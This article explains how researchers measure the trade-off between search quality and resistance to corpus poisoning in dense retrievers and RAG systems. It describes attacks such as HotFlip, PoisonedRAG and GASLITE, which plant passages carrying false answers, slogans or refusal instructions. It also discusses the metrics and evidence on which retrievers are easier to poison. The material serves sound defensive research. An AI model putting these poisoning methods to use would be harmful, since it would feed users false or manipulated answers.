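# Poisoning Robustness and Search Quality in Dense Retrievers: How the Trade-off Is Measured

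## What are a dense retriever, a poisoned corpus and the test collections used here?

A dense retriever is a search model that turns a query and the passages of a collection into vectors (lists of several hundred or several thousand numbers) and ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Many chatbots that answer from documents use one to find the text they need. Corpus poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or edits passages in the collection so that the retriever returns them for certain queries. Researchers judge defenses by how well they keep poisoned passages out of the results and by how much they reduce ordinary search quality. Both measurements depend on how the retriever scores text, what the attacker wants, and which collection the experimenters search.

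### How a dense retriever finds passages

Older search methods match words. BM25, the standard one, scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the weakness of word matching with a question about who the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings is. A passage that answers it calls Sauron a "villain" and never uses the words "bad guy", so BM25 has trouble finding it. A dense retriever can learn to place the two expressions close together.

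Their system, DPR, uses two neural networks called encoders, one for questions and one for passages. The passage encoder turns every passage in the collection into a vector in advance, and the system stores these vectors in an index. The question encoder then turns each incoming question into a vector of 768 numbers, and the system returns the k passages whose vectors score highest against it. The value of k is usually 20 to 100, while the collection in their experiments held 21 million passages.

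The score is a dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results.

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Here E_Q is the question encoder and E_P is the passage encoder. Many retrievers instead use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors so that only their directions count. The two measures are the same for vectors of length one. For other vectors, the choice of measure matters to an attacker, because under a plain dot product a passage can gain rank through a longer vector as well as a better direction.

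Two features of this design make poisoning possible. First, the retriever encodes queries and passages separately. Models that read them together judge relevance more finely, but Karpukhin and colleagues needed a score that let them compute the passage vectors beforehand. Each passage therefore has a fixed position before anyone types a query, and an attacker can try to write one whose position is close to many future queries. Second, training teaches the encoders to score pairs of questions and relevant passages above mismatched pairs, regardless of whether a passage is true or who wrote it.

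The early dense retrievers were built on BERT, a fairly small language model from 2018. Retrievers built on large language models are now replacing them, according to *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026). On thirteen collections, the best of the newer models averaged 64.9 out of 100 on nDCG@10, a score that is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results. Contriever, a BERT-style retriever that many poisoning papers attack, averaged 47.3, and BM25 averaged 42.0. The newer retrievers use quite different encoders but follow the same procedure of encoding, scoring and returning the top k.

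Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined a dense index of Wikipedia with a model that writes text, and the name retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is now used for all systems of this kind. Today, the retriever commonly fetches the top k passages, the system puts them into the language model's prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. Any poisoned passage in the top k therefore also enters the prompt.

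### What an attacker does to the corpus

An online shop might let outside sellers write their own product descriptions and use a dense retriever for search. A seller could then upload a listing for a phone case, with text crafted so that its vector lies close to those of many common searches. Shoppers looking for headphones or a kettle would find the phone case among their first results. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) gives malicious product descriptions in a site's catalog as a familiar example of corpus poisoning. Corpus poisoning leaves the retriever itself unchanged, unlike data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from.

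In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) study attackers who, like the phone-case seller, want to turn up in results for all kinds of queries. They have open platforms such as Wikipedia and Reddit in mind. The attacker has a sample of queries but does not know which queries users will type later. The attack groups similar queries in the sample into clusters and makes one passage for each cluster. The researchers add these passages to the corpus and measure the share of new test queries that return at least one of them near the top. They call this share the attack success rate. Calling it the poison hit rate distinguishes it from measures of what a language model then answers. The passages can also carry a message. In one trial, each passage had to open with a slogan about the government and chemtrails, and the attack could optimize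 only the words after it. Against Contriever, one such passage turned up for 11.7 percent of the test queries, and at least one of ten turned up for 59.6 percent.

Other attackers target a single question. In *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the attacker chooses a question and the false answer that a RAG system should give, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" The retriever must rank each poisoned passage in the top k for that question, and the language model must give the false answer after reading it. These two conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question would score very well with the retriever but give the language model no information. Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage from two pieces, one to make it rank highly and one to state the false claim. With five such passages per question added to a corpus of 2,681,468 clean ones,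 the language model gave the attacker's answer to 97 percent of the chosen questions, even though the attacker had no access to the retriever.

That 97 percent is not comparable with the figures from Zhong and colleagues, although both papers call their measure an attack success rate. Zhong and colleagues check only whether poison appears in the results for queries the attacker did not know, while Zou and colleagues check the final answers to questions the attacker picked. The poison also differs, so a defense that stops one kind of passage may do nothing about the other. Zou and colleagues point out that the near-gibberish passages from the earlier attack do not lead a language model to a particular answer.

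The passages are gibberish because the attack doesn't reward readable text when it chooses words. It adapts the method in *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which was designed to fool text classifiers by changing single characters. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a news story from the category World to Sci/Tech. The poisoning attack starts from an ordinary passage, picks one token (a word or piece of a word), and uses the retriever's gradients to estimate which replacement would most raise the passage's similarity to the sample queries. The attacker needs the retriever's weights to compute these gradients. The attack tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best one if it raises the similarity, and repeats this for thousands of steps. A defender can look for the unreadable text this produces.

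### The collections on which researchers measure search

Researchers measure search quality with test collections. A test collection has a corpus, which is the set of passages to search, and a set of queries, which may be full questions or a few keywords. It also has relevance judgments, which record which passages are relevant to each query. A retriever ranks the corpus for every query, and the experimenter checks how high the relevant passages rank. When the corpus contains no poison, the result is the retriever's clean effectiveness.

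*BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) puts 18 such collections into one format to test how well retrievers handle text and tasks they weren't trained on. The collections range from scientific papers to tweets and from 3,633 documents to nearly 15 million. The paper also reports results on MS MARCO but leaves them out of the main comparison, because most of the retrievers tested had been trained on it. Four collections appear often in work on poisoning. The sizes below are for the BEIR versions.

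| Collection | Passages | Test queries | Relevant passages per query | Source of the passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA | 57,638 | 648 | 2.6 | Investment posts on StackExchange |
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 3,452 | 1.2 | Wikipedia |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 7,405 | 2.0 | Wikipedia |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 6,980 | 1.1 | Web pages |

The queries in *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) are real Google searches, typically ones like "what color was john wilkes booth's hair". For each query, an annotator read a Wikipedia page from the top search results and marked the paragraph that answered it, if there was one. Microsoft's *MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) uses questions from Bing's search logs, typing errors included. Human editors wrote answers from about ten retrieved passages per question, and the passages they marked as useful became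 the relevant ones.

HotpotQA's questions are artificial by comparison. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, showed crowd workers two Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for a question that needs both. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album "Apple". One paragraph identifies the singer, Andrew Wood, and the other names the band, Malfunkshun. A retriever has to find both paragraphs, and missing either can make the answer wrong. FiQA comes from a challenge on financial text that Maia, Handschuh and colleagues (2018) described in *WWW'18 Open Challenge*. Its questions ask for opinions about finance, and its passages are forum posts rather than edited encyclopedia text.

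MS MARCO has about 153 times as many passages as FiQA, so fifty poisoned passages make up a far larger share of FiQA and compete with far fewer clean ones there. Two papers can also both report results on Natural Questions but have searched quite different corpora. Karpukhin and colleagues searched 21,015,324 passages cut from the whole of English Wikipedia, nearly eight times the number in the BEIR version.

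The relevance judgments have gaps, which can make a defense appear to harm search quality more or less than it does. No one can label every pair of query and passage, so annotators look at the passages that some existing search system found, and the scoring treats all others as irrelevant. Bajaj and colleagues warn that their labels are incomplete and that other passages in the collection probably answer some of the questions. Thakur and colleagues measured the effect on TREC-COVID, a BEIR collection of papers about the pandemic, by labeling 980 missing pairs by hand and recomputing the scores. The dense retriever ANCE rose from 0.654 to 0.735 on nDCG@10 (here on a scale from 0 to 1), while BM25 rose only from 0.656 to 0.668. ANCE had been finding good passages that the original scoring counted as irrelevant. If a defense replaces a labeled passage with an equally good unlabeled one, the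 score falls although the user loses nothing. If it removes a good passage that nobody labeled, the user may lose something, but the score does not fall.

All of these collections were built to test search or question answering, not security. They contain no planted passages, and their labels do not mark text as hostile. Researchers who study poisoning therefore have to create the poisoned passages themselves and decide how to write them, how many to add and which queries to attack. They can measure search quality on clean data using shared queries and labels, but they have no shared set of poisoned passages, which causes much of the difficulty in comparing papers.

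A defense can reduce search quality because successful poisoned passages and relevant passages both have vectors close to the query's. The defense has to separate them by some other sign, which will sometimes be wrong. If it demotes passages whose similarity to the query is suspiciously high, it may demote the best answer. A filter that deletes strangely worded passages can also delete a hurried forum post in FiQA. Retraining the encoder to resist attacks changes the vectors of clean passages too, so rankings can shift even for queries that no attacker has targeted. In Natural Questions and MS MARCO, most queries have a single passage labeled as relevant, and if the defense pushes that passage out of the top ten, the query's nDCG@10 drops to zero.

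## How are search quality and poisoning scored?

Every score starts from the ranked list of k passages that a retriever returns for a query. Search quality scores measure how many relevant passages the list contains and how high they rank, while poisoning scores measure whether it contains the attacker's passages. The two kinds of score use closely related formulas, but the choice of formula and k varies between studies, and researchers sometimes use the same name for two different quantities.

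### Scores for relevant passages

For a query q, let T(q) be the set of passages in the top k and R(q) the set that annotators labeled relevant. Recall@k is the share of the relevant passages that the retriever found, averaged over the queries:

recall@k = average of |T(q) ∩ R(q)| / |R(q)|

The symbol ∩ picks out the passages that two sets have in common, and the bars give their number. Success rate@k is coarser. It is the share of queries with at least one relevant passage in the top k:

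success rate@k = average of 1[T(q) ∩ R(q) ≠ ∅]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and ∅ is the empty set.

Neither score changes when a passage moves up or down within the top k. To capture such moves, researchers use nDCG@k, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain. Each relevant passage earns a credit that shrinks with its rank i. Dividing the sum of the credits by the highest sum that any ordering could reach gives a score between 0 and 1:

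DCG@k = sum of rel(i) / log₂(i + 1) over the ranks i = 1 to k

nDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the ideal ordering)

Here rel(i) is 1 if the passage at rank i is relevant and 0 otherwise. Some collections grade relevance, giving larger values to more relevant passages. With a single relevant passage, the score is 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.29 at rank 10. Dropping from rank 1 to rank 2 therefore lowers the score more than dropping from rank 3 to rank 10.

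The three scores can differ widely on HotpotQA, where each question needs two paragraphs. If the retriever ranks one paragraph first and misses the other, Recall@10 is 0.5 and nDCG@10 is 0.61, but the success rate is 1, the same as if it had found both. When a query has only one relevant passage, as is usual in Natural Questions and MS MARCO, recall and success rate are equal.

### Scores for poison

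Now let P(q) be the set of poisoned passages that an attacker made for the query q. Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, which presents a defense that reorders search results, define two scores:

poison hit rate@k = average of 1[T(q) ∩ P(q) ≠ ∅]

poison recall rate@k = average of |T(q) ∩ P(q)| / |P(q)|

The poison hit rate and poison recall rate are the success rate and recall computed on poisoned passages instead of relevant ones. The hit rate suits any attack, but the recall rate makes sense only if the attacker wrote passages for particular queries. In the attack by Zhong and colleagues, each passage targets a cluster of queries, so the attack succeeds on a query once the passage for its cluster is retrieved. If P(q) included all ten injected passages, retrieving only that one would give the query a poison recall rate of 0.1.

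Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, follow Zhong and colleagues in calling the poison hit rate the attack success rate, or ASR. They set k to 20, as do Li and colleagues in their study of retrievers built on large language models. Su and colleagues also report "retrieval accuracy", the share of validation queries whose correct passage scores higher than the adversarial passage. This is easy to mistake for a measure of search quality. Because it compares only two passages, neither k nor the size of the corpus affects it. If an adversarial passage always ranks second, just below the correct one, retrieval accuracy and the poison hit rate@20 are both 100 percent.

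A poison hit rate depends on the cut-off k and the number of competing passages. It can only stay level or rise as k grows, so the figure for the top 20 can be worse than the figure for the top 5 on identical rankings. Su and colleagues sampled 10,000 passages from each corpus to make their rates comparable across collections. Yin and colleagues rank just 50 clean passages per query along with the poisoned ones. PoisonedRAG, one of the attacks they test, adds five, so a top-50 list leaves out only five of the 55 candidates. The poison hit rate@50 can then be zero only if poisoned passages take the last five places for every query. In a corpus of millions, almost all passages rank below the top 50 for any given query.

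### One query, scored by every measure

In this example, a query has one relevant passage, R, and an attacker has made five poisoned passages for that query, each marked P. Passages A, B, C and D are clean and not labeled relevant.

| Top five, in order | nDCG@5 | Recall@5 | Success rate@5 | Poison hit rate@5 | Poison recall rate@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
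| A, R, B, C, D | 0.63 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P, R, B, C, D | 0.63 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| P, R, P, P, P | 0.63 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| P, P, P, P, P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

nDCG loses more than a third of its value when R slips from rank 1 to rank 2, but recall and the success rate stay at 1 until R falls to rank 6. A defense could therefore push the best passage down several places for every query without changing the success rate. This matters more to someone reading search results from the top than to a chatbot that puts all five passages into its prompt, because the prompt would still include R.

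Replacing A with a poisoned passage changes none of the three quality scores. nDCG scores a poisoned passage the same as a harmless irrelevant one. In *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) attacked Contriever on Natural Questions with fluent poisoned passages containing instructions to refuse to answer. nDCG@10 fell only from 0.444 to 0.410, but the language model refused to answer 44 percent of the queries. A small drop in nDCG therefore doesn't show that an attack failed.

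The poison hit rate is 1 in each of the last three rows because it counts one poisoned passage the same as five. But in the third row the language model also receives R, which can contradict the poison, while in the last row it receives only poison. This difference affects how often attacks succeed. *GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025) injects one poisoned passage per question instead of the five used in PoisonedRAG, because filling the whole prompt with poison made the attack succeed every time. With one passage, the poison still reached the top five for 99 percent of the Natural Questions queries, but GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the attacker's answer to only 55.7 percent of them.

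The poison recall rate distinguishes a list with one poisoned passage from a list with five, but it also depends on how many poisoned passages the attacker wrote. If the attacker had written only one for this query, the third row would score 1 instead of 0.2, although the user would see the same list. If the attacker writes ten, the rate cannot exceed 0.5 at k = 5, even when all five results are poisoned.

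A reader also can't work out the hit rate from the recall rate. Kim and colleagues made five PoisonedRAG passages for each of 200 Natural Questions queries and found 773 poisoned passages in DPR's top-ten lists. If each query returned only its own poisoned passages, the recall rate was 77.3 percent, but anywhere from 155 to 200 queries could have been affected, for a hit rate between 77.5 and 100 percent.

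Neither poison score depends on rank. At k = 5, a poisoned passage counts the same at rank 1 as at rank 5, even though position has some influence on the final answer. When Zheng and colleagues moved the poisoned passage from the top to the middle of the retrieved passages, the share of answers that matched what the attacker wanted fell from 54.3 to 50.0 percent, averaged over three collections.

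### Averages, ratios and missing labels

Reporting changes instead of levels also hides information. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) presents two defenses that work inside the retrieval step. It measures utility by the average drop in success rate over four retrievers and robustness by the average drop in poison hit rate, with the values for each retriever in an appendix. On Natural Questions, one setting of RAGPart lowered the success rate by about 25 points on average. That average is of little use to an operator running ANCE, which fell from 55 to 18 percent and lost two thirds of its successes, while E5 fell from 94 to 76 percent and lost about a fifth.

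The average drop in poison hit rate can mislead in a different way, because a rate cannot fall by more than its starting level. On Natural Questions, the same RAGPart setting lowered the hit rate by an average of about 44 points against HotFlip passages and about 69 points against passages that contain the query. In both cases, only about 1 percent of queries or fewer still returned poison, so the larger drop does not mean that RAGPart copes much better with copied queries. The HotFlip drop was smaller because the attack started from a lower hit rate, at only 18 percent with E5 and 10 percent with GTE, another of the four retrievers.

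Kim and colleagues use a ratio instead, which they call the filtering rate:

filtering rate = (poisoned passages in the top k before the defense − those after it) / (those before it)

This corrects for the number of poisoned passages before filtering but no longer shows that number. A filtering rate of 0.9 leaves 100 poisoned passages in the results if there were 1,000 and seven if there were 70, and both starting totals occur in their experiments. In a test with weaker poison, some attacks put no poisoned passages into the top ten, so there was nothing to filter, but the results still list a perfect filtering rate of 1.0. The rate can also be negative. A filter that removes passages with unusually long vectors scored −0.028 against one attack on DPR, which means there was slightly more poison after filtering than before. This probably happened because the experimenters replaced the removed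 passages with other similar ones, a few of which were poisoned.

No formula can make up for missing relevance labels. If A in the second row of the worked example is as good as R but unlabeled, the score falls to 0.63 even though the results are no worse for users.

Results from Li and colleagues suggest that relevance labels can strongly affect how retrievers compare. They tested the same retrievers on the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages with three sets of queries. The usual set has an average of 1.1 passages labeled relevant per query. Two small sets from the 2019 and 2020 TREC evaluation campaigns have 95.4 and 66.8, because annotators judged far more passages for each query. On the usual set, Contriever beat DIVER, a newer retriever trained for questions that need reasoning, by 9.3 points out of 100 on nDCG@10. It trailed DIVER by 0.1 points on the 2019 set and led by 2.3 on the 2020 set.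 The labels may not explain the whole change, because the queries also differ and the TREC sets have only 43 and 54 of them. Still, a defense that caused a nine-point drop on the usual set would appear to make search much worse.

Missing labels do not affect the poison scores, because the experimenters know exactly which passages they planted. They only make it less certain how much search quality a defense gives up in the trade-off.

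### Three quantities called utility

Researchers often use "utility" for whatever a defense is supposed to preserve. The word can mean search quality with the defense on and no attack, search quality during an attack, or the quality of a language model's final answers.

Kim and colleagues ran the PoisonedRAG attack against Contriever on Natural Questions, with and without GMTP, a filter that looks for words to which a language model assigns low probability. In the clean corpus, the filter lowered nDCG@10 from 0.488 to 0.452, or about 7 percent. In the poisoned corpus, it raised nDCG@10 from 0.196 to 0.445. The filter also lowered the share of correct answers from 63.5 to 59.5 percent without an attack and raised it from about 10 to 59.5 percent under attack.

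Comparing search quality with and without a defense when there is no attack shows how much the defense degrades search. Under attack, search quality improves mainly because the filter removes poisoned passages that ranked above the relevant ones. The robustness result already includes this improvement, so reporting it as preserved utility counts it twice. An operator who is rarely attacked accepts any loss in search quality from the defense on every ordinary query and seldom sees the benefit.

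Yin and colleagues use "clean utility" for both the accuracy of answers under attack and the quality of answers without an attack. On HotpotQA, compared with no defense, ProGRank raises the first from 0.009 to 0.390 but lowers the second from 0.440 to 0.304. The two scores follow different rules, so their sizes are not comparable.

Even the baseline search score, measured without poison or a defense, can depend on which attack is being tested. Some attacks are meant to work only when a trigger word appears in the query, and to test them Kim and colleagues added "iPhone" to their queries. This alone lowered Contriever's baseline nDCG@10 on Natural Questions from 0.488 to 0.444. A fair comparison needs to use the same queries for the baseline as for the runs with poison or a defense.

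Answer quality measures the retriever less directly than either search score, because a language model may answer correctly from memory when the retriever has failed. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 23.7 percent of the Natural Questions queries exactly right with no retrieved passages, while Llama 3.1 8B got 3.0 percent. The same loss of relevant passages could therefore reduce one model's correct answers much more than the other's. Answer scores also differ between collections. Yin and colleagues score clean answers by F1 (word overlap with a reference answer) on HotpotQA, exact match with the reference on Natural Questions, and ROUGE-L (overlap of words in the same order) on MS MARCO, so a drop of 0.03 is not comparable across these collections.

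The table shows what five of the papers report.

| Paper | Poison in the results | Clean search quality | Search quality under attack | Quality of answers | What "attack success rate" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGPart and RAGMask, Pathmanathan and colleagues | Poison hit rate and its average drop | Success rate and its average drop | Not reported | Not reported | Poison hit rate |
| ProGRank, Yin and colleagues | Poison hit rate and poison recall rate, k from 5 to 50 | No ranking score | No ranking score | F1, exact match or ROUGE-L without attack; accuracy under attack | Attacker's answer given |
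| LLM-based retrievers, Li and colleagues | Poison hit rate@20 | nDCG@10, no defense | Not reported | Not reported | Poison hit rate |
| GMTP, Kim and colleagues | Filtering rate, k = 10 | nDCG@10 | nDCG@10 | Accuracy with and without attack | Attacker's answer or refusal given |
| GRADA, Zheng and colleagues | Share of poisoned passages left in the top 5 | No ranking score | No ranking score | Exact match with and without attack | Attacker's intended output given |

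GRADA's share of remaining poison equals both the poison hit rate and the poison recall rate, because each question has exactly one poisoned passage. Pathmanathan and colleagues define their two rates for the top p documents but give no value for p in the definition, so it is unclear which other hit rates theirs should be compared with. Li and colleagues test no defenses, so their scores can show whether better retrievers are easier to poison, but not how much a defense reduces search quality.

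Only two of the four defense papers, the RAGPart and GMTP papers, score clean search directly, and their measures respond differently when relevant passages drop in rank. For ProGRank and GRADA, readers must infer the effect on search from the answers of particular language models. GMTP has the fullest set of results, but its filtering rate does not show how many queries still return poisoned passages. If ten poisoned passages survive filtering across 200 queries, they may affect ten queries or only two.

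## Are more accurate retrievers easier to poison?

The most recent comparison shows a weak tendency for more accurate retrievers to be harder to poison, though much of that tendency may be unrelated to accuracy. The opposite would also be plausible, even without an added defense, because a retriever that matches meaning more finely could give an attacker more to exploit.

### Eight retrievers under the same attack

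In their 2026 study of retrievers built on large language models, Li and colleagues attacked eight dense retrievers with HotFlip, a white-box attack that uses the target's own weights and gradients. Following Zhong and colleagues, they made one 50-token poisoned passage for each cluster of training queries, for a total of 10 or 50. They added these passages to the full corpus and measured the poison hit rate@20 on unseen test queries. They did this on Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA, with five random seeds each time. The results describe a worst case, since passages made against one retriever almost never worked on another.

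Contriever and BGE-M3 have BERT-style encoders, and the other six use large language models. Of those six, ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed specialize in queries that take some reasoning to match. The table shows clean effectiveness and the hit rate for 50 poisoned passages, both scored out of 100.

| Retriever | Parameters | nDCG@10, Natural Questions | Poison hit rate@20, Natural Questions | nDCG@10, HotpotQA | Poison hit rate@20, HotpotQA |
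|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq | 7 billion | 70.4 | 14.8 | 76.4 | 43.8 |
| GTE | 7 billion | 66.8 | 0.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 64.9 | 5.2 | 76.8 | 11.0 |
| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | 60.7 | 11.9 | 44.4 | 24.1 |
| BGE-M3 | 561 million | 60.6 | 21.2 | 69.5 | 55.0 |
| DIVER | 4 billion | 54.2 | 20.7 | 65.8 | 13.5 |
| ReasonIR | 8 billion | 52.6 | 3.8 | 62.8 | 0.7 |
| Contriever | 110 million | 49.8 | 94.8 | 63.8 | 99.5 |

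On Natural Questions, the least accurate retriever returns poison for almost every query, and the second most accurate returns none. But Linq, the most accurate, returns poison about four times as often as ReasonIR, which is nearly at the bottom for accuracy. A rank correlation puts a number on the overall pattern. Rank the eight retrievers from least to most accurate and from most to least often poisoned, and let d be the difference between a retriever's two ranks:

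ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 46 / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.45

This number is also positive on the other two collections, at 0.40 on MS MARCO and 0.14 on HotpotQA. A trade-off between accuracy and robustness would make it negative.

These numbers are still very weak evidence that accuracy protects a retriever. With only eight models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.45 about one time in four. The correlation also depends heavily on individual models, falling to 0.18 without Contriever and rising to 0.75 without ReasonIR. Stronger evidence would require more retrievers, preferably unrelated ones. These eight are not fully independent, since ReasonEmbed and Qwen3 share a base model. More seeds would not help, because the hit rates on Natural Questions vary by only about a point between runs.

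An attack on five dense retrievers by Zhong and colleagues in 2023 shows how easily a pattern of this kind can mislead. With 50 poisoned passages on Natural Questions, the hit rate@20 was 99.4 percent for the original Contriever, which was trained without labeled question-passage pairs. It was 80.9 percent for Contriever-ms, which was further trained on MS MARCO, and between 18.8 and 34.3 percent for ANCE and two versions of DPR. The gap between the two Contrievers was much wider on MS MARCO, at 98.6 versus 34.9 percent. Training on labeled data appeared to protect retrievers considerably, but 500 passages were enough to reach at least half of the Natural Questions queries with every retriever.

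Li and colleagues reran the original code for their 2025 reproduction and got a hit rate of 95.3 percent for Contriever-ms on MS MARCO, instead of 34.9. With a single passage on Natural Questions, they got 48.4 percent instead of 0.5, and they suspect a typing error in the original paper. Both versions of Contriever are therefore easy to poison, so labeled training data can't explain most of the difference between Contriever and the other retrievers. The "Contriever" in the 2026 study is also Contriever-ms, the version with further training, and its 94.8 percent on Natural Questions is close to the 96.0 percent in the reproduction.

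### Vector length, size and training data

Contriever ranks passages by dot product, so a longer vector can raise a passage's score, while the other seven retrievers in the 2026 study use cosine similarity. This difference has little to do with accuracy. In the reproduction, Li and colleagues measured vector lengths on ArguAna, a small collection of arguments. Under Contriever, ordinary passages had a length of about 1.69 and poisoned ones about 8.51. At those lengths, a poisoned passage with a cosine of 0.15 would outrank an ordinary passage with a cosine of 0.7. The extra length greatly helps an attack on many different queries, because no single direction can be close to all of them.

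Dragon+ also scores passages with dot products, but it was much harder to attack. Its embeddings of poisoned passages had a length of 70.87, only 8 percent more than the 65.65 for ordinary ones. Nobody has yet explained why embeddings can reach such extreme lengths in Contriever but not in Dragon+. Contriever's position in the table is due in large part to how it scores passages, so it should not count as evidence that inaccurate retrievers are easy to poison.

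Model size is another possible explanation. The two smallest retrievers in the table have the highest hit rates on both collections. Li and colleagues also attacked three sizes of retriever within one model family, Qwen3. On HotpotQA, the hit rate fell from 25.1 percent with 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0 percent with 8 billion. It also tended to fall with size on MS MARCO, but on Natural Questions the 4-billion version had a slightly lower hit rate than the largest one. Larger Qwen3 retrievers also search better, so accuracy and robustness improve together in this family. Size could therefore produce a positive correlation between accuracy and robustness across models even if retrievers of equal size faced a real trade-off. Larger models may also be harder to attack with a given method without being fundamentally safer.

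Training data could also affect both search quality and resistance to poisoning. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, suggest that retrievers are easier to poison on queries unlike those in their training data. Their example is the original Contriever, which was not trained on MS MARCO. For some MS MARCO queries, it returned poisoned passages made by stringing sample queries together, a method that failed against most other retrievers. If Ben-Tov and Sharif are right, a retriever trained on queries like those in a test collection will score better there on both measures, without either advantage causing the other. Checking this would require knowing what each model was trained on, and GTE's developers have not documented its training data or methods.

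### Does 0 percent mean that GTE is robust?

GTE retrieved no poisoned passages on any of the three collections, whether the attack used 10 or 50 passages, and with all five seeds. Either no set of 50 short passages can be retrieved for a noticeable share of queries, or such sets exist and HotFlip failed to find them. Both explanations fit the same hit rates, so only a stronger attack, or a calculation of what an ideal attack could do, can distinguish them.

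Ben-Tov and Sharif provide both for nine other retrievers. Their attack, GASLITE, also uses gradients to pick replacement tokens, but it changes up to 20 tokens per round instead of one and averages the gradients over 50 random variations of the passage. Because the attacker has to upload text rather than tokens, GASLITE also discards any candidate whose text would be split into different tokens from the ones the attack chose.

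Ben-Tov and Sharif's easiest test used one poisoned passage against one known MS MARCO query. Each passage had to open with a fixed toxic sentence, and the attack could write about 100 tokens after it. The older HotFlip attack got its passage into the top ten for only 35 percent of the queries with the retriever E5 and 27 percent with GTR-T5. GASLITE reached first place for every query with all nine retrievers. HotFlip's low figures therefore showed a weakness of the attack, which Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute mainly to its tokens changing when the passage was converted to text.

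In a harder test, similar to the one that GTE passed, the attacker adds 100 passages to MS MARCO and tries to get them retrieved for all kinds of unseen queries. For comparison, Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated an ideal attack that places vectors directly, without searching for text that would produce them. They grouped the sample queries into 100 clusters, placed a vector at each cluster's average, and counted how many test queries would return one of these vectors in the top ten.

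| Retriever | Similarity | nDCG@10 | Hit rate@10, HotFlip | Hit rate@10, GASLITE | Hit rate@10, simulated ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | Cosine | 41.8 | 1.4 | 9.5 | 47.1 |
| Arctic | Cosine | 41.8 | 2.1 | 18.6 | 81.1 |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 41.2 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 40.7 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| Contriever-ms | Dot product | 40.7 | 2.3 | 53.9 | 62.0 |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 39.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
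| ANCE | Dot product | 38.8 | 5.1 | 12.9 | 39.0 |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 36.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Contriever | Dot product | 20.6 | 4.4 | 93.6 | 96.1 |

HotFlip's hit rates are about 5 percent or less on all nine retrievers. The simulation shows that some of these retrievers are safe, but that the low rates badly understate the risk for others. With MiniLM, ideally placed vectors would reach only 1.3 percent of the queries, so an attacker using this strategy would gain very little from a better method of writing text. Such vectors would reach 81.1 percent of the queries with Arctic, which is protected by the difficulty of finding text that produces them. That protection may shrink as attacks improve, and GASLITE already reaches nine times as many queries as HotFlip did.

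The simulation is a reference point, not a strict upper limit, because other ways of dividing up the queries might work better and because, for dot-product models, it uses vectors no longer than those of the longest ordinary passages. The HotFlip column also shows how fragile these numbers are. Contriever-ms has a hit rate of 2.3 percent here, but the reproduction reports 95.3 percent on the same collection with half as many passages. The required toxic sentence, the tokens lost in conversion and the shorter result list presumably explain most of the difference.

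With these nine retrievers, the correlation between accuracy and robustness against GASLITE almost disappears, at 0.07. It is −0.33 without the original Contriever, and −0.8 among the five retrievers that use cosine similarity. Five models are too few to establish a trade-off, even with a correlation that strong, and two of them are closely related because Arctic's developers built it by further training E5. The sign of the correlation depends mostly on which retrievers the researchers included.

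Nobody has reported a GASLITE result or an ideal simulation for the 7-billion-parameter GTE. The closest evidence comes from three other retrievers that Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked. The 1.5-billion-parameter Stella uses a Qwen2 language model, as GTE does. The other two are the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and GTE-ModernBERT, which shares GTE's name but has a different kind of encoder. When GASLITE targeted one known query, its passage reached the top ten every time with all three retrievers. Another test used ten passages to target unseen queries about a single concept, such as Harry Potter or mortgages. Averaged over eight concepts, the hit rate@10 was 20 percent for Stella, 43 percent for Qwen3 and 53 percent for GTE-ModernBERT.

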